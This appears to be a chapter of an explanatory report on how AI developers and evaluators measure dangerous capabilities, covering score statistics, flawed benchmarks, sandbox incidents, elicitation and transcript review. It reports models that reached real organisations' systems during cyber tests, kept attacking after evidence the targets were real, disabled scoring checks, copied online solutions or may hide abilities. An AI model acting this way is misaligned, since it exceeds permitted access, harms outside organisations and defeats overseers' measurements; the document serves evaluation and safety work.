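When testing agents, the evaluator also has to prevent them from accessing the grading. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine learning results, a separate agent calculates each score on data that the tested agent never sees. Another agent, which the researchers checked against human judgement, reads each run's records for signs of reward hacking. The researchers acknowledge they still lack a baseline from human scientists.

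### How much a score can prove

Suppose the model answers 60 of 100 independent questions correctly, and the developer wants to show that it scores below the virologists' 65%. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. That range includes 65%, so the developer can't conclude that the model scores below the virologists.

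With 100 questions, the model would have to score 55% or less to support that conclusion. With about 370, a score of 60% would be low enough. Even then, a model whose true rate is 60% would score above 60% about half the time by chance. To have a four-in-five chance of supporting the conclusion with such a model, the developer would need roughly 750 questions. These calculations treat the virologists' 65% as exact, which it isn't.

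The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If the test has five questions about each of 20 failed experiments, one error in interpreting an experiment may make all five answers about it wrong. If answers about the same experiment have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 questions provide only as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 43% and 77%.

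Agentic tests can have too few tasks for the formula to work. If a model fails all ten tasks in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never succeed at further tasks. Wilson's method, which the laboratory trial in the previous section used, gives an upper limit of 28% on the success rate. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

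#### Repeating the questions

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so evaluators often run each question several times. This removes some of the noise, but running 100 questions ten times is not equivalent to running 1,000 different questions once. How much repeats help depends on what the developer wants to claim.

Keller and colleagues distinguish between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. In the example, the variance of a single answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If 0.16 of this comes from some questions being harder than others and 0.08 from the model's inconsistency on each question, the standard error for generalized accuracy with *k* runs per question is √((0.16 + 0.08/*k*)/100).

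Running each question ten times reduces the margin of error only from 9.6 points to 8.0, because the test still has just 100 questions. The interval, about 52% to 68%, still includes 65%. Benchmark accuracy covers only these 100 questions, so the differences between them no longer matter, and the standard error is √(0.08/(100 × 10)). The interval narrows to between about 58% and 62%. The developer could then say that the model is below 65% on these questions, but the threat concerns the questions a novice would ask, which are not on the test. A developer that reports a narrow interval from repeated runs in a system card should state which kind of accuracy the interval describes.

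#### Accounting for difficulty

The NIST report's main addition is a way to get more information from the same data by estimating each question's difficulty. In its simplest form, a generalized linear mixed model assumes that the log odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the AI model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and when its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. If many AI models answer the same questions, a statistician can estimate the abilities and difficulties together. When the assumptions fit the data, this gives estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower uncertainty intervals.

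The method also shows whether an evaluator would learn more by adding questions or by repeating existing ones. On two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83%. In the first task, which was about small tables of data, some questions were much harder than others, but the models answered each one fairly consistently. In the second, which was about whether arguments were logically valid, the questions differed less in difficulty and the models answered each one less consistently. Adding questions would therefore help more in the first task, and repeating them would help more in the second.

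Evaluators can partly check the assumptions, and a question with an odd difficulty estimate may contain a mistake. The approach is probably less useful for a dozen long agentic tasks, which are too few to show how difficulty varies.

### Saturated, contaminated and broken benchmarks

All these calculations assume that the questions are sound and that the model hasn't seen them. Both assumptions become less likely to hold as a benchmark ages.

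A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are close to the highest achievable and differ by no more than the measurement error. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) checked 60 text benchmarks that appear in developers' technical reports and found high or very high saturation in 29.

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. It is broken if its scoring rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. Broken tasks lower the highest score a model can reach without cheating, so a benchmark may saturate well below 100%.

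The Forum's April 2025 report listed several benchmarks then in common use: LAB-Bench and WMDP for biology; MMLU, GPQA and PubMedQA for general knowledge; and, for autonomous capabilities, SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software. Of these, SWE-bench has the best-documented decline. The report also mentioned virology troubleshooting questions, but evaluators could no longer use them to rule out danger once o3 outscored most experts on them.

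#### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed. The model is given a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix, and passes if its version satisfies hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound, which it published as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500 tasks, the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were missing from the description, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

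The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which it chose because they were the most likely to be faulty. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the rest were sound, a model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, the audit would mostly miss tests that accept incorrect fixes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the bug correctly.

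OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. When prompted, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced fixes or task descriptions from the benchmark. Contamination and unfair tests reinforce each other, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that wrongly rejects other solutions.

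OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the full set). In another, with five engineers reviewing each task, the count was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. The true number could be higher, since nobody reviewed the tasks the filter didn't flag.

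The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the models that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. This is partly because some tests were too lenient, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks.

OpenAI conducted both audits itself, and it has an interest in how people judge coding models, including its competitors'. However, it was criticising a benchmark it had helped create and another it had recommended five months earlier. Nor was it alone in doubting SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from an index of coding agents in mid-June.

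OpenAI did not name a replacement this time and called for new benchmarks written by experienced programmers. Writing tasks from scratch and keeping them private reduces contamination. Adding a unique marker to the files also helps, because developers can use it to exclude them from training data. Writing new tasks costs more than collecting bugs from the internet, and outsiders can't inspect private tasks for faults. A developer can also run a public benchmark alongside a fresh private one, as OpenAI did for Astra. If the two are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public one may have been trained on it.

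### Isolating the test environment

In a cyber evaluation, evaluators tell an agent to break into a system, and they often remove the safeguards that would stop it. The agent should therefore work in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't reach real systems. Isolation also makes the results more reliable, because an agent with internet access may find the answers online, and results are hard to reproduce if the websites it uses keep changing.

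In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's environment was never sealed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations for AI developers. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target also shared its name with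 a real company.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, that its initial search had missed and that nobody had noticed for about seven months. Its September follow-up describes a further search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other kinds of evaluation, which found no other cases of similar severity.

Meta's case appears to be similar. ComplexDiscovery writes that Meta confirmed that its evaluator had misconfigured a test, which gave the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. Meta had not confirmed a report that the model also altered that company's internal systems.

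#### Who has to check

When a contractor builds the environment and the developer supplies the model, each may assume that the other has checked the connection. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about it. Either could have found the problem by testing the connection beforehand or reading the logs. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

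That is a sensible position for a developer, because the developer chooses to run the model without safeguards, knows the most about what the model can do, and can withhold it until someone has verified the environment. The contractor still has to secure what it builds. The useful detail in a system card is who tested the isolation and when.

#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. It soon restarted the internal ones, but the pause in external testing lasted "several weeks", according to Reuters. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that external evaluations had resumed under new conditions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had also suspended some higher-risk training on unreleased models.

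Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out conditions for every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. Before the test begins, the evaluator should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model goes outside the permitted scope. For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the model can carry them out.

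Evaluators must also confirm that every task has a solution. A broken task is a safety problem as well as a measurement problem, because an agent that can't reach its intended target may look for another one. This happened in two of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July.

The prompt should state which systems the model may touch, and it should forbid internet access rather than claim there is none. A false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. But better wording would not have been enough. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated. In September it partly withdrew this explanation, having found that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems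 were real, Claude Mythos 5 usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The environment therefore has to contain the model even if it ignores its instructions.

Some tests need internet access to be realistic. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate cyber test, and on 4 August it reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions there as well. For each test that needs such access, Anthropic now decides with the external evaluator whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for common standards on internet access during pre-release testing and promises a white paper on the subject.

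## Drawing out what the model can do

Elicitation aims to remove obstacles to a model's performance, such as an unclear prompt, the wrong tools or too little time, before anyone draws conclusions from its score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* measures the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have improved performance by the same amount. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2025, cites gains of five to twenty times.

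How much an evaluator can still improve a model's performance depends on what the developer has already done. METR (2024) tested agents built on several versions of GPT-4 and found that OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised their performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own improvements to prompts, tools and computing budget added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The 8-point result is dated because recent models make much better use of a large computing budget.

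### Starting with the claim

Elicitation starts with deciding what claim the result should support. A developer might want to claim that a new model can't enable a small criminal group to break into a company's network. Such a group might have a few thousand dollars, one competent programmer and freely available agent software. A state agency could do more with the same model because it has specialists who can build a harness for a single target.

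AISI describes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and their access to computing. Attackers need knowledge of the field to write useful prompts and recognise a good answer. Like the capability threshold, this description should be written down before testing begins, so that the developer can't dismiss an inconvenient success as something no real attacker would manage.

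### Choosing the version of the model

A developer usually has several versions of a model, from different points in training and with different safeguards. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) recommends that evaluators run several versions and use the highest-scoring one, or explain why they expect their chosen versions to score highest.

Testing a claim about dangerous capabilities usually requires a low-refusal model, one that rarely declines requests. A criminal group would respond to a refusal by rewording the request or looking for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards. People keep finding new jailbreaks, so a refusal on the day of the test is weak evidence of what the group could obtain a month later.

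A low-refusal model is only a stand-in for the model the developer will release. The training that removes refusals may also affect other skills, and the developer may have applied it to an older snapshot. Evaluators can check whether the stand-in is weaker by running both models on ordinary programming tasks, which neither should refuse. Some external evaluators can't get a low-refusal model. Evaluators without one should report how many tasks the model they tested refused.

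A hosting company may also serve a weaker copy of the model. Some companies store the model's weights at lower precision to save money, or limit how much text the model can read at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests running a few tasks first and comparing the results with published scores. A large gap is a reason to investigate before spending money on the full test.

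### When fine-tuning is worth the cost

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the task or on rewards for completing it. It's clearly warranted when an attacker could do the same, such as when the developer will publish the model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it through a paid service. It's also warranted if the threat model includes theft of the weights or misuse by employees. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, prompts and tools may be enough, unless the model keeps refusing or the evaluator suspects it is hiding an ability.

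*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, before release by training versions of it to be as dangerous as possible. For biology, the company collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while letting the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag exercises. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the High threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities.

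These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They are better evidence than a test of the original gpt-oss, because anyone who downloads the weights can train away its refusals. But they show only what OpenAI achieved with its own tasks and training methods, and someone who spends more or finds a better method could get further.

#### Experiments on hidden capabilities

Researchers have tested how well fine-tuning draws out a model's abilities by first hiding those abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could tell how much of the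 ability each method had missed.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability on tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations didn't fully recover the ability, however many the researchers used. When they had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability, unless the demonstrations were too poor.

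*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared more methods on similar models. Fine-tuning worked best. Training the model not to refuse was the next choice when good demonstrations were unavailable, and a combination of prompting techniques worked reasonably well when the evaluator couldn't train the model. No prompting method recovered the ability in models where the researchers had hidden it with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing.

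The models in Greenblatt and colleagues' main experiments had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the researchers knew the models had hidden abilities. Fine-tuning may also recover an ability more easily when it was hidden by fine-tuning than when it is hidden for some other reason. The experiments are good evidence that failure under ordinary prompting does little to show that a model lacks an ability, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning would reveal every ability in a current model.

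#### What it costs

If four demonstrations are enough, a specialist who takes three hours to write each one, at $150 an hour, would charge only $1,800. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks with reliable scoring, an environment to run them in and enough computing power for thousands of attempts. Whatever the method, the developer ends up with a more dangerous model than it started with, and has to guard it.

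The developer may also have nobody who can write good enough demonstrations. If the model is better than the available experts at finding software flaws, their examples could teach it to do worse. Rewarding the model for successful attacks then makes more sense than training it to copy human ones.

Fine-tuning doesn't replace other elicitation methods, because it doesn't measure what the model gains from tools or a better harness. A very large fine-tuning run can also teach the model something new, in which case the results don't measure what the existing model can do. A developer that plans to publish the weights still needs to know what the model could learn from such training.

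### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI recommends testing a claim about what a model can do with the "strongest credible" setup, meaning the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. For a claim that one model is better than another, it recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and running both models in the same harness or the same small set of harnesses. For its own models, OpenAI wants the tests to include at least a baseline run in Codex, its coding agent.

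The difference matters most on long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a long cyber attack produces far more. A harness with compaction replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary that the model writes, so the agent can keep working without losing track of which passwords it has found. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on the company's cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must break into over many steps. An evaluator who left compaction out would have underestimated GPT-5.5 and might have ranked it below a model that performs better with a full context window.

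The Frontier Model Forum recommends prompting all the models in a comparison the same way. The International Network says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that the prompt may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another.

The evaluator can improve the prompt by clarifying the instructions or suggesting that the model break the task into parts, but the prompt shouldn't contain the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single words from French. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary would supply the ability the evaluator wants to measure. Likewise, an evaluator could tell an agent which tools are installed on its machine, but not which flaw to exploit, unless a real attacker would know that too.

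Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. More effort usually helps but costs more. The evaluator can also have the model write several answers and choose the best, or run several copies that criticise one another's plans. The evaluator should record each setting tried and its results, including settings that made performance worse.

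#### The limits of a fixed setup

To track progress over time, UK AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness. AISI says that without the cap, recent models succeed too often for it to calculate their time horizons, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. It acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do.

A fixed token budget can distort the comparison as well. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures cyber tasks by how long they take an expert, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend among models from the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that compared its new model with the previous one only at 2.5 million tokens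 would underestimate how much had changed. Testing both at several budgets avoids this and keeps the comparison fair.

### Tuning on some tasks and reporting on others

If an evaluator tries 20 prompts and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. Suppose all 20 are equally good and the model's true success rate is 50%. On 25 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, or about 69%. In practice some inflation remains, but it is usually smaller because all the prompts are tested on the same easy and hard tasks.

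The International Network's guide of July 2026 therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. The evaluator uses an exploratory set of two to five tasks to see how the model behaves and try things by hand. The evaluator then uses the tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, to choose prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which the evaluator uses once, after tuning, to produce the reported score.

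The sets must not overlap, and the evaluator shouldn't look at the evaluation set during tuning. Near-duplicate tasks should all go into one set. If five tasks involving the same flaw in the same program are split between sets, a prompt that happens to suit that flaw will appear to work on new problems.

With 100 tasks, the evaluator might use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final test. A score of 50% on 24 tasks has a margin of error of 20 percentage points, which is too wide for most decisions. With 1,000 tasks, 200 would probably be plenty for choosing a prompt, and testing on the other 800 would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb because each set needs to be large enough for its purpose, whatever share of the tasks that takes.

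The guide doesn't cover agentic evaluations, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. A cyber evaluation may have only a dozen long tasks, so a quarter of them would be just three. The evaluator would do better to tune on similar tasks from elsewhere and keep all twelve for the final score. METR's guidelines assume a similar arrangement, with a separate suite of tasks for development.

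Tuning a harness too closely to one set of tasks can also make a model look less capable than it is, because instructions written for those tasks may hurt its performance on new ones. If the score drops sharply on the final test, METR suggests also trying an agent less adapted to the tuning tasks to see whether it does better.

### Sorting the failures and deciding when to stop

Elicitation is mostly reading failed attempts and deciding what to do about them. METR sorts failures by how easily the evaluator could fix them.

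| Failure | Example | During tuning | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix works on nearly any task | The harness cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Make an honest effort to fix it | Leave it |
| Tradeoff: the fix may cause problems on other tasks | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a reasonable fix, or decide to correct each case | Leave it, unless the evaluator decided to correct such cases |

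Correcting failures in the final test breaks a basic machine learning rule against changing a test once it has begun. METR allows it because an attacker would also fix a harness that cut off the instructions. Counting an affected attempt as a success seems too generous, since the model might have failed at the next step. Rerunning the attempt takes more resources but avoids guessing whether the model would have succeeded.

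An evaluator who wants a low score could abuse this discretion by rerunning only the attempts that went well. METR treats a significantly lower score after reruns as evidence of gaming. It also asks for a written explanation of every attempt that fell short of the best possible score, which a third party can check against the transcripts.

Evaluators can stop tuning once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five most important. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could find a way by trying a hundred ideas, but ideally another team does try, to check whether the declaration was justified.

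UK AISI's protocol includes some of the same steps, such as fixing obvious failures, giving the model suitable tools and trying every prompting technique that might help. It puts more emphasis on experimental method. Researchers should establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data out of tuning. They should also report techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI wrote the protocol to make results comparable across its own teams, whereas METR wanted a score that would remain valid if someone later put moderate effort into improving it.

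An evaluator could use AISI's protocol to plan the experiments and METR's categories to handle the failures. METR's guidelines cover failures in more detail than AISI's protocol but are also more tentative. METR published them before running a complete evaluation with them, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

They also take time. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this level of elicitation within a month, while the Forum estimated that a complete bottleneck assessment would take a couple of weeks at most. A developer that wants to follow METR's guidelines therefore has to build the harness and start tuning on earlier versions of the model.

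### How performance changes with the budget

Even with a good harness, the result can depend on the token budget. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI had run with Irregular. Until November 2025, a larger budget had rarely made much difference, because agents lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

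Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would reach about 35% at 100 million tokens.

Not all other fields follow this pattern. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level, or above the top of its usual range.

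| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

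The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Larger budgets could add little on the software benchmarks because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely changed even with more than 600 times as many tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code or trying an exploit.

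The token budget matters a lot in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI reports that in a UK AISI evaluation on a cyber range, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 59% is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. On a range with 32 steps, a model that completed 10 steps would reach about 16 if the increase is relative, and about 29 if it is in percentage points. The 59% is also the largest gain, so it may not apply to every model.

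One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours to complete. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues looked at five models on this range with up to 100 million tokens each. Three were still improving at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving at a low level, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off after completing most of the steps. A plateau can therefore mean that a model is stuck or has little left to gain.

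#### Choosing a budget

The length of a task is a starting point for setting an agent's token budget. AISI compared cyber and software tasks and found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly with the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Individual tasks vary a lot, so evaluators can use these figures only to check whether a planned budget is far too small.

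The evaluator then has to check whether the curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues divide the improvement over the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, to get the rate of improvement per tenfold increase in budget. If a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, the rate is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. They treat a curve as nearly flat when the rate is below 1 point.

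This is a strict test. AISI's set has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, so five attempts at each make 355 attempts per model. One extra success in the last doubling adds 0.28 points, which puts the rate at 0.94, and two put it above the limit. All ten models that AISI ran on these tasks were still above the limit at 50 million tokens. But an evaluator who reports that a curve is "still rising" should also give the number of late successes, since it could be as low as two.

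### What a success costs

An attacker only needs one attempt to work, so a low success rate isn't necessarily reassuring. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and each attempt costs $80, a success costs $80/0.05 = $1,600 on average. Twenty attempts cost the same and, if they are independent, have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of producing at least one success. For a 95% chance, the attacker would need 59 attempts, which would cost about $4,700. A criminal group with a few thousand dollars could probably afford that.

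The estimate's accuracy depends on how accurately the success rate was measured. If the 5% comes from one success in 20 attempts, Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 23.6%. The cost per success could then be from about $340 to $9,000.

The calculation also makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. A rate of 5% across many networks might mean that the model always breaks into one network in twenty and never into the others. Repeated attempts on a single well-defended network would then be useless. But the calculation still works for a group that doesn't care which company it robs, because it can try twenty different networks. In either case, the attacker must be able to tell when an attempt has worked, and early failures must not alert the defenders. In biology, each failure could waste weeks of laboratory work, so the price of the tokens would hardly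 matter.

Irregular calculates the cost per success from test results by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI proposes using this measure to choose a token budget. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. For example, attempts capped at 5 million tokens might cost $2 each and succeed 1% of the time, which is $200 per success. With a cap of 20 million, they might cost $6 each and succeed 12% of the time, which lowers the cost per success to $50. With a cap of 50 million, they might cost $12 each and succeed 20% of the time, which raises it to $60.

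The lowest point shows what an attacker trying to save money would spend, but a developer that wants to know what the model can do at all needs to test beyond it. In the example, stopping at 20 million tokens would save money but miss two-fifths of the successes, probably including those on the hardest tasks.

Cost is a weak reason for a large developer to stop there. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, 70 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $3,500. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 on easier challenges to almost $100 on a few of the hardest.

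### Lower bounds and realistic attackers

If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as performance under a particular harness and budget. Even a score that has levelled off may still understate what the model can do, since it shows only that more tokens didn't help in that harness. McFadyen and colleagues describe their methods as deliberately simple and expect more elaborate ones to do better. The developer therefore needs some safety margin between the score and its threshold.

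One objection is that no real attacker has unlimited resources, so testing as if they did will make models look more dangerous than they are. OpenAI accepts a version of this objection for tests of safeguards, where too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe an attack is.

The objection is weak when it concerns money. The budgets that reveal new abilities in cyber tasks cost tens of dollars per attempt, and prices tend to fall after a model's release. Using a larger budget doesn't take much skill either, because raising a token limit is easy and agent software with compaction is widely available. Building a custom harness takes skill, but one expert can share it with people who couldn't build it themselves.

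A low score is more convincing when the test gives the model help that an attacker wouldn't have. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 25.2 points if the models learned whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points if they didn't. Even the smaller gain counts a question as solved if any of the answers was right, although a user would have to know which one to believe. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

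Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the threat. An attacker can see when they have broken into a computer, so telling the agent that it has found the flag gives it little extra help. A novice can't so easily check a diagnosis of a failed cell culture, so a test that tells the model when its diagnosis is right would exaggerate how much the model helps. Giving the model demonstrations written by experts the attacker couldn't hire would also exaggerate this.

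So the developer should remove help that its chosen attacker wouldn't have, but shouldn't keep the budget low just because most users would spend less. It can then publish the whole curve and mark each kind of attacker's budget on it to show what that attacker could do. The developer can stop testing at the criminal group's budget, even if the curve is still rising, and make a claim about that group at current prices. If the price per token halves, the $1,600 success will cost $800, and the developer will need to check the claim again.

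## Checking whether the model's behaviour distorted the score

Even a well-built test with a generous budget can give a misleading score if the model doesn't attempt the task as the evaluator intended. It may find the answer online, decline to help or do badly on purpose. It may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Evaluators look for these problems in the transcript, which records the model's instructions, its messages, the commands it ran and their results, and sometimes its reasoning.

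| Behaviour | Effect on the score | Signs in the transcript | Check | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | Success in very few steps, searches for the answer, attempts to reach the grader | Compare each success with the intended solution | Count the run as a failure, and report how much this changes the score |
| Refusal | Too low | An apology, work on something else, a claim that the task is impossible | Repeat the task with a low-refusal model | Report the number of refusals and use the repeated runs |
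| Sandbagging | Too low | Reasoning about the cost of a high score, failure on easy tasks but not hard ones | Compare results with and without a reason to do badly, or fine-tune the model | Treat the score as a lower bound |
| Evaluation awareness | Either direction | Remarks about a test, a scenario or the purpose of the exercise | Remove the clues and run the test again | Report how often it occurred and make a narrower claim |

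### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut that doesn't demonstrate the capability being tested. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described cases that CAISI had found by searching its old transcripts. Some were solution contamination, where a model gets information that reveals the answer. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet. Other cases were grader gaming, where a model meets the scoring criteria without doing the task. Some models disabled the checks that their code had to pass. Others crashed a server with a generic denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the flaw named in the task.

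Successful cheating of each kind appeared in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of CAISI's transcripts for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and in at least 4.8% for its version of CVE-Bench. The rates on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified would barely change an average score, but they can matter more for a single model. For example, only GPT-5 and o3, out of at least 11 models, used online solutions on Cybench.

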